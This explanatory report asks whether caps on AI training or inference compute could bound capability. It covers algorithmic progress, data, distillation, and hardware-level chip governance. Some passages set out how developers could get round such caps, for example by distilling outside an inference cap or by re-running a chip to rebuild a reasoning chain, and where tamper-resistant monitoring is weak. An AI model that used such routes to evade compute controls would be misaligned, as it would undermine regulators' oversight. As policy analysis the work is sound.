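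In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation a main weakness, because the original LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23. Gundlach told him that the project had little compute. The LSTMs may also have had worse settings than the transformers. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so they accept that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. I expect careful tuning at larger scale to change the numbers a good deal, but the gap more than triples within the measured range, which is hard to dismiss.

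### Why the rate depends on the reference point

Suppose developers invent nothing after the transformer and only train larger ones. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, and on the team's curves the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows roughly as the cube root of compute. Over six years, compute grows by a factor of 4.1^6, or about 4,750, and the advantage grows by the cube root of that, about 17. A researcher who compares each year's largest transformer with an LSTM will therefore report that algorithms improved by 1.6× a year, while one who compares it with an earlier transformer design will report no improvement.

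Gundlach and colleagues calculate an efficiency gain of 63 per cent a year for modern mixture-of-experts transformers measured against LSTMs, but zero against ordinary transformers, because the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2× in their model as compute grows. Both measurements are correct. A developer under a fixed cap on training compute gets none of the 63 per cent, since all of it comes from using more compute.

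Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concludes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the well-known halving of training compute every eight months is mostly an artefact of this kind. A commenter on his essay doubted that, because the data behind the estimate include many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute. This should in principle let a statistical model separate the effect of date from that of compute, though the commenter added that the two are so strongly correlated that the results are very noisy. Ho himself accepts that much of the measured progress could come from scaling up a few inventions.

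The distortion is smaller when the reference is recent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

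Davidson guesses that AI companies compare new methods with their own recent ones in this way, and that scale therefore inflates their figures only a little. If so, the LSTM result is a poor reason to discount a company's claim of fast progress over the past year. A regulator that caps training compute could ask developers to do the second calculation at the cap.

### The case for low caps, and its limits

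Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the earlier version of the MIT figures to a world where nobody trains with more than 10^18 FLOP. With actual compute growth, efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the same inventions would yield a 155× gain, and the compute needed for a given loss would halve about every 13 months instead of every 7.

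Almost all of the 155× gain comes from the switch to transformers. For a developer who already had the transformer in 2017, later refinements added about 1.33× at small scale and mixture-of-experts designs added 2×, for a total of 2.7× by 2023, or 18 per cent a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold margin under a training cap would last about 42 years, compared with 6.3 years at 3× a year. This is the strongest empirical argument that low caps would hold, and Forethought concludes from the evidence on scale that the draft treaty needs its restrictions on research less than its drafters thought.

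The argument is weaker for caps at the levels people have proposed. The treaty allows 10^24 FLOP, which is 77 times the 2023 figure in the MIT calculation. A developer at that ceiling already has the full benefit of the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and the cap only stops that benefit from growing. A cap on inference alone doesn't stop the growth, because developers could keep training with more compute.

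The experiments also leave out much of what has made models more capable. They measure how well a network predicts web text, and they cover advances only up to 2023. They test only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the stage that produces today's reasoning models. The team took its figure for data from other studies and left it out of the 3,360×. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the ablations don't cover, including an optimiser called Muon that the commenter credits with a gain of about 2×. Gundlach replied that the team knew of these techniques but had set out to explain a period that ended in 2023.

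The gains from post-training may also depend on scale. In reinforcement learning, a model tries problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, so a model too weak to succeed has nothing to learn from. Forethought thinks such methods likely help more at large scale but finds no conclusive evidence.

### Better data and the nanochat comparison

Ho doubts that changes in design can explain all of the efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At his best guess of 10× a year, training became about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two models' algorithms look fairly similar. He thinks better data explains much of the gain.

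Beren Millidge had argued for this at more length in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, and Millidge thinks the name is misleading. Developers used to train models on raw web text. Now they filter and rewrite that text, generate more with other models, and tailor the data to the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on this work. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue by August 2025.

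An experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares the gains from better model design with the gains from better data. The model design changes from that of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The data changes from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by software that predicts which text will improve a model. Taken at face value, the result suggests that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data, although the experimenters call that reading naive.

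Byrnes tries to divide up the gains in one well-documented case. Nanochat is a small open-source language model by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. That is a fall of about 600× in seven years, or a halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
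- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from using the hardware more fully
- 8× from better data

Only the improvements in learning algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40× reduction, or about 1.7× a year, so only part of the fall in price would still be available under a FLOP cap. As a rough check, Nanochat trains for three hours on eight H100 chips. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, that is at most 9 × 10^19 FLOP, while the usual estimates for GPT-2 are above 10^21. The saving in operations is therefore at least tenfold, which is consistent with 40×. The split between algorithms and data is much less certain. Byrnes has never trained a language model and offers his numbers only as a plausible story.

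These data gains weaken the argument for low caps. Nanochat uses very little compute, and Byrnes estimates that better data helped it more than better algorithms did. The effect of filtering may even shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps at small amounts of compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, better filtering would help a developer under a cap more than one without a cap.

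The MIT result and the data explanation can both be right because they concern different measures. Ho and colleagues estimated the 22,000× figure from loss on fixed collections of text. A carefully chosen training set improves that loss only slightly, but it can greatly improve scores on science questions. Scale-dependent designs may therefore explain most of the progress in predicting text, while better data may explain much of the progress in the abilities that worry regulators.

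Ho gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, which scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training with about the same amount of compute. Ho infers an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year between 2020 and 2025. Both models used less than the treaty's 10^24 FLOP. gpt-oss-20b also uses only 3.6 billion weights for each token, where GPT-3 uses 175 billion, so a token takes about a fiftieth of the compute. It writes a chain of thought, which uses up some of that saving, and part of its ability may come from larger models. But it is still a case of large gains without more training compute, which the pretraining experiments would not have predicted.

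### Whether scarce compute slows discovery

A cap could also work indirectly, by depriving researchers of the compute they need to find better methods. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute and hardware each took to develop. About half would still have been possible under a cap set at the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

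His count gives every innovation the same weight, but the MIT results suggest that some are worth far more than others. The two most valuable in those results needed very different amounts of compute. Strict caps would have allowed the experiment behind the transformer's 352× gain. The larger model in that experiment trained in three and a half days on eight P100 chips, which are much slower than H100s. The experiments behind Chinchilla's 3.7× gain would have exceeded either limit many times over, because DeepMind trained more than 400 models, some with over 10 billion weights.

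Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker reach a more restrictive conclusion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They study the length of tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. In their model, compute increases this length directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better algorithms. Because compute and task length both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, task length would also grow half as fast.

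On this model, progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing entirely. But the model assumes that better software can't sustain further improvement without more compute. That assumption is hard to test against the historical record, because compute and algorithms improved together throughout. The model also concerns the growth of all the compute that researchers use, while Barnett's limits apply to individual projects, so a laboratory could still run more projects every year.

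Researchers have trouble judging methods at small scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers without much compute would also reject a method that does worse at small scale but better at large scale. More compute also makes some discoveries easier. Forethought observes that in 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so a government that let training runs grow while trying to suppress research would probably fail to keep such methods hidden.

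If a limit on training binds everyone, it doesn't matter whether researchers overlook a method that helps only above the limit, because nobody could use it. The limit protects against methods that work below it but take large experiments to discover. Chinchilla's recipe is partly of this kind. If only inference is capped, researchers can run those experiments, and a method that helps only in a very large training run still counts toward B(C) if the finished model can run within the cap.

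## How distillation and longer reasoning move capability under a cap

A cap on inference leaves developers free to use more compute in training, and distillation is a direct way to use it to produce a model that needs less compute to run. Developers train a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger or slower one (the teacher). They generate the teacher's outputs once, and afterwards only the student has to fit under the cap.

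### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct next token at each position. Suppose the text reads "She poured a cup of tea". After "of", the model assigns a probability q to every token in its vocabulary, and its loss is −ln q(tea). If it gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, no matter how it divides the other half among tokens such as "coffee", "water" and "gravel".

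A teacher supplies a probability p for every token, and the student's loss becomes

loss = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

where the sum runs over all tokens a. If the teacher gives tea 0.6, coffee 0.3 and water 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the loss is 0.97. The lowest possible loss here is 0.90, which the student reaches only by matching the teacher's probabilities exactly. The student therefore learns how plausible each alternative was, which the single word in the text doesn't reveal.

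Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, combine the two kinds of training in one formula:

student loss = (1 − λ) × loss on the text + λ × loss against the teacher

plus a small term that keeps training stable. In their experiments they set λ to 1, so the student learned only from the teacher.

Developers can also have the teacher write worked solutions and train the student on them as ordinary text. This doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so one company can do it with another company's model. If the solutions include the teacher's chain of thought, the student learns to reason in the same way.

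The one-off cost of distillation is roughly

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher learned from. The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher to produce its outputs, and the third is the teacher's own training, which drops out if the teacher already exists. From then on, each token costs about 2 × N_S FLOP.

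These costs can be small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token. Writing those tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training a 32-billion-weight student on them takes 7.7 × 10^20. The total is about 1 per cent of the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty allows for post-training. (It leaves out the student's earlier training, since developers usually start from a model that can already write.)

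A rule that caps inference has to specify whether it covers a teacher model generating training examples. If it doesn't specify this, all the compute used for distillation falls outside the cap.

### What a controlled study found

Busbridge's team, mostly at Apple, trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, the amount of text it learns from, and the teacher's loss. The formula's predictions were off by about 1 per cent or less, even for models stronger than those used to fit it.

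In these experiments, the teacher's size affected the student only by changing the teacher's loss. Lowering that loss improved the student up to a point, then made it worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and attribute it to a difference in how well the two models can learn. A weak student can't imitate a very strong teacher closely enough to benefit from it.

They also found that distillation gives a student of a given size a lower loss than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that, a student that learns directly from text does at least as well. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is better at every budget.

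On this evidence, distillation saves training compute but doesn't lower the best loss that a model of a given size can reach. A developer under an inference cap, with unlimited text and training compute, would gain nothing from distillation. But good text is scarce, and the study measured only how well models predict web pages. It didn't test students trained on solutions that a teacher writes after long reasoning, which can include solutions to problems that nobody has solved on the web.

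### Small models that match larger ones

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Epoch AI gives their scores on the mathematics tests AIME and MATH and on GPQA Diamond. The second column compares the number of weights each model uses per token with the number R1 uses.

| Model | Compute per token, relative to the teacher | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
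|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion weights | 0.86 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 0.38 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 0.19 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.04 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the 7-billion-weight student scores within five points of its teacher using a fifth of the compute per token. The smallest student still solves most of the MATH problems, but on GPQA Diamond it scores only somewhat above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The compute saved under a cap therefore depends heavily on the task. It also depends on how many tokens each student writes, which the scores don't reflect.

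GPT-5-mini is a more recent example. Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's mini models that they plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models often do worse on tasks that rely heavily on factual recall, and developers may have tuned them to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original could keep the same broad range of abilities.

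In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason the inference compute needed for a fixed quality has fallen by about 3× a year. In his account, the largest models keep improving, companies distil them into small ones, and the small ones pass thresholds that used to require a large model. The DeepSeek results make this believable, but Byrnes offers no measurement. Testing the claim would require finding out which of the models that reach each score with the least inference compute were distilled.

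At least two other changes could explain part of the trend. One is the growing use of overtraining, which means training smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size, relative to that recipe, falls to 0.58 times its previous value each year. At constant training compute, this alone would cut compute per token by a factor of 1.7 a year, with some loss of quality.

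Models have also learned to reason more briefly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 per cent in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The total cost fell only about threefold, because each token cost almost three times as much. A small copy of a large model would normally have cheaper tokens, so this result doesn't fit the simplest version of Byrnes's account. It might fit a broader version, since Byrnes also counts training a model to reproduce with little reasoning what another achieved with a lot.

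If Byrnes is right, the fall in inference compute depends on a supply of better teacher models. A cap on training would then slow that fall, while a cap on inference alone would not.

### Whether there is a smallest model for a task

Distillation would offer less of a way around a cap if some abilities needed a model above a minimum size. In the usual scaling law,

loss ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β

more training text reduces only the last term. Even with unlimited text, a model with N weights can't get below E + A/N^α, so overtraining a small model eventually stops helping. Estimates of where this happens vary. Ruiloba Portilla cites one that puts the critical size at about 30 per cent of what the Chinchilla recipe would choose. He also cites a study that went as far as 10,000 tokens per weight, 500 times the usual ratio, with no harm to the loss. The formula itself is a fit to current transformers,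 and a better design could have a smaller A or a larger α.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of its training data a small model fails to learn. They began with a simplified problem in which a model with N units learns a mixture of tasks, each made up of several features. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task. They prove that the best possible model with N units learns only the N features with the highest utility.

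Suppose a common task makes up 95 per cent of the data and a rare task 5 per cent, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its strength times its task's share of the data, so the common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A model with four units therefore uses all of them for the common task, and a model needs a fifth unit to learn the rare task's first feature. If the rare task's share rises to 15 per cent, that feature ranks third and three units are enough. The theorem gives a minimum model size for each mixture of data, and a developer can lower that size by changing the mixture.

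To see whether language models behave in the same way, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of two invented tasks, one of which was to learn a hidden order among 100 arbitrary tokens and say how two of them compare. The frequency of these examples ranged from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches. When the examples were rarer, only the larger models learned the tasks well enough to answer cases they had not seen.

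Small models seem to fail at the rare task because they forget it between examples. Each example changes some weights, and training on common text then changes them back before the next example arrives. In a larger model, the common tasks leave more weights undisturbed, so the effect of the rare examples can accumulate. When the team kept the total number of examples constant but spaced them further apart, the loss on the rare task rose.

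These experiments support the theorem's prediction, but they don't prove a minimum size for language models. Huang and colleagues emphasise that small models can represent tasks they fail to learn, and developers can often teach them those tasks in further training. They suggest that adding more examples may be more efficient than enlarging the model. Distillation can supply those examples, so model size limits developers least when they know which rare ability they want.

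Factual knowledge sets a firmer, provable minimum on model size. A memory of n bits can be in only 2^n different states, so no program can store more than n bits of arbitrary facts in it. If a museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, its exact opening year takes about 9 bits to store. A billion such facts take about 9 billion bits, so a model with 16-bit weights needs at least 560 million weights to store them.

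Current models need several times more than the theoretical minimum. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights on random data, which a model can reproduce only by memorising. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. An earlier estimate, from models trained on invented facts, was about 2 bits. At these rates, a billion founding dates would fill 2.5 to 4.5 billion weights. Both rates were measured on one family of models, and a better method could come closer to the theoretical limit.

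There is little sign so far that models of a given size are holding more factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity and tested 100 open models with known release dates. If knowledge became compressible at the Densing Law's rate for general ability, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The estimated rise was 0.13 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Li accepts that reasoning skills fit into ever smaller models, and gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on broad tests.

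But this floor sets a minimum for memory, while a FLOP cap limits operations. For mixture-of-experts models, Li finds that the total number of weights predicts factual knowledge better than the number used for each token. A developer can therefore add knowledge without adding much compute per token. A program can also look up a fact in a database with almost no compute.

Epoch AI thinks that models below some size are probably too small to be generally skilled at long tasks, however developers distil them. It gives no figure for that size, and the claim is a judgement rather than a measurement.

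### Trading more training for less inference

Distillation and overtraining are among the ways to use more compute in training so that a model needs less at inference. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated the size of this tradeoff from published results on language, vision and games. They conclude that in most tasks, increasing training compute by one or two orders of magnitude (OOM) lets a developer reduce the compute per inference by at least one OOM without losing performance.

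Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs 10^16 FLOP to answer a question, and the law caps inference at 10^15 FLOP per answer. On this estimate, a developer could produce an equally good model that fits under the cap by using between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP for training. If the law also limits training to 10^25 FLOP, the developer can't do this. An inference cap is therefore considerably more restrictive when combined with a training cap.

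The estimate combines several techniques. Overtraining cuts inference compute by up to a factor of five but takes about 16 times more training compute. Pruning removes the weights closest to zero, retrains the network, and repeats. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, shrinking the network to a tenth of its original size takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. In the largest vision models the two researchers examined, pruning cut inference compute tenfold without harming performance.

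The savings don't simply multiply. Overtraining and pruning both make the model smaller, so Villalobos and Atkinson doubt that a developer can get the full benefit of both. They expect combinations of techniques to save at most two or three orders of magnitude in most tasks. Many models released since 2023 are heavily overtrained, so developers already have part of the saving.

In tasks where a program can check answers with little compute, such as coding and formal proof, a developer can replace three or four OOM of training with five or six OOM of inference by generating a huge number of attempts and keeping one that passes. Under a cap, the developer would make the opposite trade. A system that now succeeds only after a million attempts might be replaceable by a model that has a few thousand times more training and needs very few attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in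 the largest of these figures because they extrapolated the trend to twice the range of their data. But if the trend holds, a cap that seems very strict for today's sampling methods would leave a lot of room for better-trained models.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off between training compute and tokens in newer models. He combined published benchmark results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, grouped the models by training compute and by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. He found that, at a score of 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, ten times more training compute reduced the tokens needed by a factor of fourteen.

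The saving in FLOP is smaller, because a model with more training usually has more weights. If compute per token grows as the square root of training compute, as Villalobos and Atkinson find it roughly does, each token costs 3.2 times as much, and the compute for the test falls by a factor of

14 / 3.2 ≈ 4.4

This is close to the lower end of their range. The models with more training may also be newer and use better methods, in which case training compute explains only part of the difference.

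The gain from longer reasoning varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which was released the same day and had about a ninth of the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to benefit most on the harder benchmarks. It uses only 1.4 times as many weights for each token, so in this case nine times the training compute added little to the compute needed for inference.

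The exchange between training and inference compute has limits at both ends. A model with little training reaches a score that extra tokens don't improve, and models with more training score higher at every token budget. Villalobos and Atkinson also find that extra training stops helping if the model has too little inference compute to use. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* says that the exchange works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. This limit would be useful to a regulator if it held for every method, but the evidence comes from known techniques. Villalobos and Atkinson rule out a much wider span only if future techniques behave like present ones.

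### Turning long reasoning into training data

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a loop that developers might repeat many times. They let a model reason for a long time to get better answers than it normally gives, train a new model to give those answers without the long reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. If the loop works, each model gives better answers than the last without needing more compute to answer. The compute-intensive reasoning takes place during training, so a cap that applies only to finished products doesn't limit it.

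DeepMind used this loop in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. A neural network suggested moves and evaluated positions, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times before each move to look ahead. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the loop continued for 40 days and 29 million games.

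The final program had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network was rated 3,055. It had learned enough from searches during training to play at a professional level with a tiny fraction of the compute per move. But more than 2,000 rating points depended on searching during the game, so a strict cap on compute per move would have weakened the program greatly.

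Parts of the loop have been observed in language models. DeepSeek trained small models on the long solutions of a larger one. The small models copied its way of reasoning, so they save compute mainly on each token and don't show that a model can learn to skip the reasoning. The fall in tokens on FrontierMath shows models reaching the same score with less reasoning, but not how OpenAI achieved it. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of its predecessor, o1, which would be one turn of the loop.

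The process may also stop early. Ord suggests that each round might need a larger model or take too long, improvement might level off quickly, or the loop might work only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. And if the conjecture behind the proofs about chain length is true, some step-by-step tasks have long cases that no training can teach a transformer with a fixed number of layers to answer immediately.

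In October 2025, Ord wrote that no one had yet seen a laboratory use the full loop successfully for language models. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla concluded that the conditions for it were in place, because models had become smaller and reasoning much cheaper to generate. He couldn't tell from his data whether any company was running the loop.

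## What a proof would have to assume about the best algorithm

Studies of trends, scale and distillation cover only existing methods. To derive a capability bound from them, a regulator has to add an assumption about methods nobody has built, and the bound depends heavily on that assumption.

### The conditional proof

Suppose the best current method needs compute C0 to reach level L, and the best possible algorithm could reduce that requirement by at most a factor of H. Headroom is C0 / C*(L), so the assumption says that

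C0 / C*(L) ≤ H, and therefore C*(L) ≥ C0 / H

Any cap below C0/H is also below C*(L), so no program that fits under it can reach L. If C0 is 10^18 FLOP and H is 1,000, every cap under 10^15 FLOP is a capability bound at level L.

The argument is valid, but it only rearranges the definition of headroom. The earlier margin calculation estimated how many years known methods would take to use up a factor of 1,000, but H has to hold for all future methods.

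Any error in C0 also carries over to the cap. If a secret method already reaches L with 10^16 FLOP and could still improve by a factor of 1,000, a safe cap would have to be below 10^13 FLOP.

A regulator could avoid both numbers by restricting which programs can run. If the hardware accepts only programs from some set A, the regulator needs an upper limit on

B_A(C) = the largest S(a) among programs in A with cost(a) ≤ C

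This is never larger than B(C) and may be far smaller. Alternatively, the regulator could look for a minimum value of C*(L) that doesn't depend on current methods. Five premises could complete a proof in one of these ways:

- only a program that the regulator has approved can run
- only one class of architecture can run
- the dangerous task has a proven compute lower bound above the cap
- the machine's memory is too small to hold what the task needs
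- headroom is at most H

### Running only an approved program

If A contains a single program, better algorithms outside A don't affect the bound. An examiner can run the program on every question in a fixed list, and its score is an exact bound for that list, without any theory.

Users will ask questions that aren't on the list, and tests don't give an upper limit for those. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that even small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

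A language model can also carry out other people's programs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a suitable transformer can simulate a Turing machine at about one token per step, so a user could describe a program in the prompt and have the model follow it. This is very inefficient. In the earlier parity example, a 10-billion-weight model could write 50,000 tokens under a cap of 10^15 FLOP, so it could follow a program this way for at most 50,000 steps, while an ordinary computer could perform about 10^15 operations under the same cap. The inefficiency helps the regulator only if the approved system can't run code. If it can, A contains every program that the machine can hold.

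The premise also requires hardware that runs nothing else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for controlling AI chips. One proposed design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, and each counts down a licensed allowance of computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up at most half a per cent of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. The cheapest option adapts the performance counters already in H100s, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined operator, because software can access those counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

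Ansari cites an assessment that no working prototypes of these designs exist, and an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough chips. A chip that counts operations would still have to check that the weights it loads are the approved ones. Older chips would have no such controls, so inspectors would have to find and monitor them. *The Closing Window* predicts that containing a dangerous model in this way would require monitoring even small clusters, which might be prohibitively difficult.

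Even so, this premise has an advantage over a lower bound or an estimate of headroom, because engineers could make it true by building something.

### Running only one class of architecture

A looser rule might allow any transformer with a fixed number of layers, but no other design. Theorems about what such a network can compute in one pass would then apply to every permitted system. The regulator would still need chips that can't run other designs and a theorem that rules out the dangerous task at a realistic size.

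Ordinary AI chips don't enforce such a rule. They mainly multiply large tables of numbers, an operation nearly all neural networks require. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy across ten architectures. That figure comes from settings where operators cooperate, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. The software distinguishes training from other computing, which is easier than telling one architecture from another.

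A chip with a transformer's structure built into its circuits would enforce the rule but still allow a huge number of programs. A model with 10^10 weights of 16 bits each has 2^(1.6 × 10^11) possible settings, all of which use the same compute per token. B_A(C) is the score of the best setting, and developers keep finding better settings through improved data and training. The cap doesn't limit that search, because it restricts only the number of operations in a pass, not their usefulness.

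The theorems do not rule out most of what a regulator would worry about. With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can do anything an efficient program can do, and the proven minimum lengths for such chains are far too small to be useful. A rule against chains would be stricter but hard to enforce. Even if the chip returned only one token at a time, the operator could recreate the chain by adding each token to the input and running the chip again.

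### A proven lower bound for the dangerous task

If every dangerous system had to solve some problem that provably takes 10^20 FLOP, a cap of 10^19 FLOP would prevent every such system, whatever algorithm it used. Proving this would require a precise mathematical definition of the problem, a proof that every route to the harm involves solving it, and a lower bound on the compute it takes at realistic problem sizes. Theorists can rarely prove such bounds for practical problems, and even if they could, it would still be difficult to prove that every route to the harm involves the problem.

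Suppose success at any one of the tasks T1, T2, ..., Tk would be enough to cause the harm. The cap then has to satisfy

C < the smallest of C*(T1), C*(T2), ..., C*(Tk)

so the easiest route determines the safe cap. *The Closing Window* counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a model that does, or if somebody could modify it to do either. Each of these covers many tasks. A lower bound for designing a pathogen from scratch, for instance, would give no protection against a system that persuades a biologist to do the work.

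An argument about old computers shows how such a bound can fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has guessed that a superintelligence could write a program with human-level general intelligence for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Steven Byrnes recounts the discussion in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He found no written justification for the guess. One objection he found is that processing live video takes at least a few operations per pixel per frame, which is already more than a 286 can do.

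If the camera produces 30 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels, three operations per pixel come to about 28 million operations a second, while even the fastest 286 chips ran at about 25 million clock cycles a second. This is a real lower bound for a program that uses every pixel, since it can't use a pixel without reading it. But the bound applies only to systems that need this much video. A dangerous system could use 320 by 240 pixels at 10 frames a second, which takes only 2.3 million operations a second, or it could communicate in text and need no camera.

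### A memory too small for the task

Limits on memory have a firmer basis than limits on compute, because no program can store more than n bits of arbitrary information in n bits of memory. If a dangerous ability requires K bits of information that a program can neither compress nor work out when needed, a machine with fewer than K bits of storage can't have that ability.

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, looks for a safety rule based on memory and speed. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The author notes that engineers can handle uranium safely because a field called nuclear criticality safety tells them how to avoid a chain reaction. The essay wishes for a similar tool for computers, a function

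AGIT(architecture, time, flops, memory) → true or false

that would report whether a machine with those resources could become a dangerous AGI. The author accepts that the function might not have an answer for every machine, but thinks that even a partial one would be useful. Wherever it correctly returned "false", it would give a capability bound.

The essay illustrates the problem with a story in which astronomers find a damaged alien probe carrying plans for several computers and programs to run on them. Nobody knows what the programs do or how efficient they are, so people can safely run them only on a computer that would be safe with any program. Similarly, a bound on B(C) has to hold for any program that could run on the available compute.

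The essay's candidate for a safe machine is the Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s with 64 KiB of memory (65,536 bytes) and a speed of about 25,000 FLOP/s. The author reasons that a dangerous AGI would have to manipulate people, the physical environment or other computers. Manipulating people probably takes fluent language. A typical person knows about 20,000 words, and a plain list of only 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes. Manipulating the environment takes some ability to simulate it. Simulating a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules, with nine 4-byte numbers for each molecule at the start and again at the end, takes

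1,000 × 9 × 4 × 2 = 72,000 bytes

Neither fits in 64 KiB.

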